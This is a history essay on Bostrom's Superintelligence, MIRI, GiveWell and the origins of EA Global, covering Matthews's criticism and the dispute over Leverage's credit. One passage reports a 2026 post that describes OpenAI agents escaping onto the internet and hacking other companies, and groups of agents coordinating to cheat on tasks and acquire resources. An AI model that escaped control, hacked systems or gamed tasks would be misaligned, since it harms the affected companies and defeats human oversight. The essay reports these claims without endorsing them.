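Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. It described several ways in which people might create an intelligence far beyond their own, argued that the default outcome would probably be catastrophic, and assessed strategies for avoiding this. MIRI already knew the argument. Muehlhauser had started a reading group on a nearly complete draft in 2013, and had written that the book organised research by MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and others. He valued it partly for its shared vocabulary, because he and his colleagues had often spent the first hour of a conversation working out what the others meant.

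The book also gave people outside MIRI a detailed version of the argument to assess. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recommended it without endorsing everything in it. GiveWell repeated Bostrom's examples of an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis and one that turns everything into paperclips. It stressed that the AI in these examples pursues the flawed goal people gave it and does not misunderstand what they want. Yudkowsky had said the same about the smiley faces.

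GiveWell still thought useful tools might come before AI with goals of its own. It was also unsure how quickly AI would overtake people, since chess programs had taken decades to go from matching strong players to beating everyone. But it found most of the published criticism of Bostrom unconvincing, and concluded that the risks were plausible and serious enough to prepare for. In January 2014, Karnofsky had told Yudkowsky that very general AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. GiveWell's page put more weight on the danger, though it was not a personal statement by Karnofsky.

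In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky asked who was working on how an AI could learn what to value. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. By 2015, Amodei and Steinhardt were advising GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project on the science. Less than two years after the conversation, GiveWell listed research areas the two had highlighted, with ways for algorithms to learn values at the top.

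Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers, when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Many prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. Karnofsky and Amodei had said in 2013 that it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety, and these events support their view. However, GiveWell was unsure how many of the signatories were worried about losing control of AI.

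### The speakers and critics since then

In mid-2014, MIRI planned to keep reducing its public outreach. In 2015, Muehlhauser left for a research job at GiveWell, and MIRI researcher Nate Soares replaced him on 1 June. In his farewell message, Muehlhauser wrote that his enthusiasm for MIRI's work was "as strong as ever" and that he would keep donating and giving advice. His new job included looking for opportunities for donors in areas such as nutrition science, according to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015).

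MIRI has since reversed its policy on outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed MIRI's new focus on policy and the public. The reader agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve technical alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, fast enough to keep up with AI's capabilities, so the remaining option was to slow AI down. The reader also wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge would be suited to the new work.

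In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, no longer puts money aside for old age, since he thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity in the coming ten years. In 2014, MIRI thought AI smarter than humans might not arrive until after 2050.

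A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the events since then in a post with the same main title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They described AI agents at OpenAI that escaped onto the internet and, in July 2026, hacked other companies. They also described groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are evidence for MIRI's old claim that an AI may seek resources its makers never meant it to have, but weaker evidence that an AI with almost any goal would do so.

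Amodei now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity is about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the institutions to handle it. But he rejected "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thinks humanity can overcome the risks if it confronts them directly.

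His company has also reported something close to the self-improvement that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described. The weekly newsletter *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Faster research makes the 2014 argument less speculative, though it is not the same as an AI repeatedly redesigning itself.

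Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion. The day before, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported both events in *AISN #86* for the Center for AI Safety, which had led the statement. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which set out five things he wants AI legislation to include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

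## How the Summit became EA Global

By December 2014, four months after the Summit, CEA was planning a successor event. A CEA project called Effective Altruism Outreach was raising money for 2015, when it planned to promote new books by MacAskill and Singer, set up a fund for new projects, and run a conference. In the appeal for donations, *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!* (2014), Niel Bowerman described EA Global as "a reimagining of last year's EA Summit", with linked events on three continents.

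### The handover

Anders has since said that Leverage handed the Summits to CEA, which renamed them. CEA's announcement of the 2015 dates, *Save the date for EA Global in August*, fits this account because it introduced EA Global as that year's Summit under a new name. One reader of Bowerman's appeal thought it sounded as if CEA was "taking over" the Summit, but thought this made sense if nobody else would have run it. It is unclear who first proposed the change.

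Leverage may have had less reason to run a conference by then. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2019), who ran CEA in 2018 and later joined Leverage, explained on Leverage's behalf why it had organised conferences. Its leaders had concluded that other organisations would not do enough to grow the movement, and they thought worries about branding and overly rapid growth were overblown. They went ahead on their own instead of talking the disagreement through, which Hesketh-Rowe called too adversarial and apologised for. By the end of 2014, CEA had staff who worked only on outreach, so Leverage's original complaint mostly no longer applied.

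CEA was now responsible for the conference, and Kerry Vaughan of Effective Altruism Outreach led the work on EA Global with help from Leverage. Bowerman wrote that Leverage's Tyler Alterman "practically feels like part of the team", and Vaughan regularly consulted two people who had worked on the earlier Summits. According to Anders, Leverage also helped with operations at the 2015 event.

The original plan was to hold all three events at the same time. One reader asked whether it would be better to spread them out, so that people could hear about the events they had missed. Vaughan replied that simultaneous conferences could share live video and feel like one community, that outsiders "instantly get the wow factor", and that staff could finish everything in a weekend. Bowerman hoped they would also help promote the books. Vaughan was unsure about the plan and invited people to argue against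 it. CEA later announced dates that spread the events over a month.

Bowerman worried most that low ticket sales would leave the conference with a large loss. The outreach project was due to run out of money the following month. It was seeking £139,000 for all its work in 2015, and a donor had tentatively offered about half. Another reader worried that an embarrassing incident at any of the events could damage the movement's reputation, and thought this had been a real risk at the 2014 Summit too. Vaughan accepted that more events made an incident more likely, but thought people would find it easier to dismiss an incident at one of three sites than one at the year's only gathering.

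Peter Hurford, one of the people behind the 2014 survey, asked whether the movement was becoming too dependent on CEA. Bowerman agreed this was a danger and said CEA was planning reforms to make it easier for projects to leave. A colleague disagreed, arguing that CEA employed a smaller share of the people working on effective altruism than ever before.

### Three conferences in a month

The first and largest of the 2015 conferences took place at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. *New EA Global* (Alterman, 2015) advertised tickets for $200 less than the previous year. The price would have been $400 if the comparison was with the Summit's standard ticket.

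| | 2014 Summit | EA Global 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Leverage | CEA, with help from Leverage |
| Place and date | Berkeley, 2–3 August | Mountain View, 31 July–2 August; Melbourne, 14–16 August; Oxford, 28–30 August |
| Planned size | 175 people | A few hundred at each event |
| Speakers | Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (at the Summit or the Retreat), probably Thiel | Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Bostrom and MacAskill in Mountain View; Dan Ariely and Jaan Tallinn on the Oxford programme |
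| Recordings | None found | Most of the Mountain View sessions |

Some of the three events were grander than others. In the comments on CEA's anniversary post *10 years of EA Global* (2025), an attendee who had arrived in Melbourne knowing nobody recalled a small, simple event with carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. The conference photo shows many people who later became that attendee's colleagues and close friends.

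Record-keeping improved greatly. Jeff Kaufman, who spoke at Mountain View about global poverty, indexed the videos in *EA Global Videos* (2015) because they were hard to find on the film company's channel. The index lists about 30 sessions, most of them with a recording. They include MacAskill's opening talk on the history of effective altruism, which the EA Forum hosts as *Will MacAskill opening talk 2015*, without a transcript.

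Three sessions in Kaufman's index have titles about AI or existential risk, but he found a recording of only one, Bostrom's talk "Astronomical Stakes", which has a title similar to that of his paper "Astronomical Waste". In another recorded session, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, GiveWell, GiveDirectly and others gave updates on their work.

The best-known session was a panel on superintelligence, moderated by Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute. The panellists were Musk; Bostrom; Soares, who had just taken over at MIRI; and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to press coverage, Russell said that AI research should be about building systems that benefit humanity. Kaufman marked the panel's video as missing, along with the video of "How to make a difference in X-Risk", a discussion that also included Soares. He last updated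 the index in August 2016, so the videos may have appeared since.

Yudkowsky also appeared, but on a recorded panel about communicating complex ideas. The index lists him there as author of the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, not as a MIRI researcher.

### Dylan Matthews's criticism

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, spoke on the conference's media panel. About a week later he published an article about the weekend, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews admired GiveWell's use of evidence and the movement's concern for factory-farmed animals. But he thought a movement that had begun by fighting global poverty was turning into one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. He also found it very white, very male and dominated by the tech industry, and suspected that its members had persuaded one another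 that the best way to save the world was to do the kind of work they already did.

Several people at the conference told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI risk. Matthews, quoted in Philanthropy Daily (2015), said they were relying on the expected-value argument that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would outweigh stopping the genocide of a billion people.

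Matthews answered with a version of Pascal's mugging, which the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) excerpts. A wizard says that humanity is about to go extinct and offers to prevent it with a $10 spell. Even someone almost certain that the wizard is lying should pay, because with 10⁵² future lives at stake, the tiny remaining chance is worth 10³² lives. Matthews's point was that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, as some attendees did when he challenged them, but a weaker one to people like Yudkowsky, who thought the danger from AI was likely.

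Matthews also criticised the movement's enthusiasm for "meta" work. He warned that if effective altruists took it too far, they would become very good at recruiting more effective altruists but not necessarily at helping anyone.

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that people focused on AI were a minority, and that just before the superintelligence panel the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy. They rejected the "rounding error" remark, calling it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty. They argued that even someone who cared mainly about the long term had reason to reduce poverty, because healthier and better-educated people make societies richer and less prone to conflict.

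They conceded that effective altruists could be self-congratulatory and that the movement should be more diverse. They wrote that not everyone should work on AI risk, but that some people thought the right number was "quite a bit above zero". One commenter thought "some" was too weak, arguing that many people who would not give their own money to an AI charity would still want some of the world's money to go to AI safety.

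The blog Earthbound Report (2015) pointed out that Matthews had seen only one of the three conferences. The Melbourne conference had a session on parasitic worms, a standard global health topic.

Kaufman took a different view in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015). He thought the advocates of AI risk work were wrong, though not obviously so. But he argued that most donors to AI charities would have spent the money on themselves if they had never heard of effective altruism, so their donations took little from other causes. Some people did switch from Oxfam to MIRI, but he thought far more had started giving, or giving more, to charities that fight poverty.

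Matthews was right about the direction of the movement, since by 2024 AI had narrowly overtaken global poverty as its members' top priority. The claim that AI was crowding out poverty is weaker, at least for the first year. GiveWell's top charities received about $28 million through its recommendations in 2014, and MacAskill told the 2016 conference that the yearly figure had passed $100 million. The AI sessions were also a small part of the programme at Mountain View, although they had the most famous speakers and only one session was billed as being about global poverty.

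### The dispute over credit

Some critics on LessWrong believe that CEA has written Leverage out of the history of effective altruism. One wrote that CEA had misrepresented that history, and sometimes even lied, to avoid mentioning Leverage. The same critic recalled "dubious" statements in a talk by Ord and MacAskill, but was going from memory and did not quote any.

The history in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA* supports the complaint about silence, but not the one about lying. The 2015 entry correctly states that CEA began to run the EA Global series that year, but doesn't mention that the series replaced an existing conference. Neither the Summits nor Leverage appears anywhere on the page. Since the page lists CEA's own activities, it didn't need an entry on the Summits, but a few words about where EA Global came from would have fitted easily.

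The critic probably had in mind Ord and MacAskill's opening talk at EA Global in San Francisco in 2016. It doesn't mention Leverage or the two earlier Summits either. Ord introduced his account of events at Oxford as "not the whole story", which would excuse the omission if he had covered only Oxford. But he also described what was happening elsewhere, including GiveWell, LessWrong and Felicifia, a small utilitarian internet forum. He said there were too many organisations to list, and he left out MIRI as well, so Leverage was not the only notable absence. The transcript contains no false statement about who started the conferences.

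CEA had at first been more open about this history. Bowerman's appeal and the 2015 announcement both called EA Global a continuation of the Summit, and Bowerman praised the collaboration with Leverage. CEA later stopped discussing this history and has not resumed. Its 2025 anniversary post said EA Global began as an experiment to bring together a "primarily virtual community", although many in that community had already met at the two Summits.

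One LessWrong commenter offered the sympathetic explanation that CEA's staff might have suspected Leverage was a dangerous cult but lacked evidence they could share, and that crediting it for the Summits would have sounded like an endorsement. The critic thought this was part of the reason, but that CEA also wanted to protect its reputation from an association that looked bad. Both were guessing at CEA's motives. The first commenter still thought that giving no talks on the movement's history would have been better than giving incomplete ones.

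Leverage's claim to have run the first effective altruism conference is open to challenge, because Giving What We Can held weekends in Wales that could count as the first. In the 2016 talk, Ord showed a picture of a debate in the grounds of a Welsh castle and mentioned various retreats, without dating them. However, he described them as gatherings for people in Oxford, whereas the 2013 Summit brought together staff from organisations across the movement. Anders claimed only that the Summit was the first *large* conference, and Hesketh-Rowe made the weaker claim that Leverage ran "some of the first".

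Leverage's later reputation makes the argument over credit more heated. The anonymous post *Leverage Research* (2018) alleged that Leverage staff had secretly discussed participants in the Pareto Fellowship, a programme for promising newcomers that Leverage ran with CEA, and had spread negative information about rival organisations. In the comments, one applicant recalled that they had to practise an introspection technique during the interview and felt "humiliated and manipulated", and a second described a similar experience. Anders replied that keeping track of workshop participants was ordinary good practice, and that Leverage mapped people's minds only at their request and kept the results private, but he apologised for a lack of transparency. Another commenter wrote that Leverage had probably employed "a whole lot" of racists, then withdrew this as a mistake but still thought about five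 was plausible. Someone who had met around 15 of the staff replied that they often seemed like typical effective altruists, and Hesketh-Rowe found them welcoming and respectful. A commenter on LessWrong later wrote that Leverage "now appears to be a cult".

### The Summit's return and EA Global today

The name came back in August 2018 with a new EA Summit, separate from EA Global. Anders intended to speak there about planning ambitious projects, but said that Leverage would not officially present anything. Forum users were wary of the connection to Leverage and advised people to talk to someone they knew before attending. Anders agreed, saying this was sensible before any event lasting several days. By 2019, Hesketh-Rowe was promising that Leverage would run no more movement-building projects. CEA also used the word "Summit" in 2020, for an online EA Student Summit.

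EA Global has become much larger than either of the original Summits. By August 2025, CEA had run 24 of the conferences, and those since 2018 had drawn more than 18,000 attendees. On average, attendees rated their time there as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative, though people who have just enjoyed a conference may not judge the alternatives well. *EA Global 2026* (IvanB, 2025) described London 2025 as the largest so far and announced three conferences for 2026, in San Francisco, in London and on the US East Coast.
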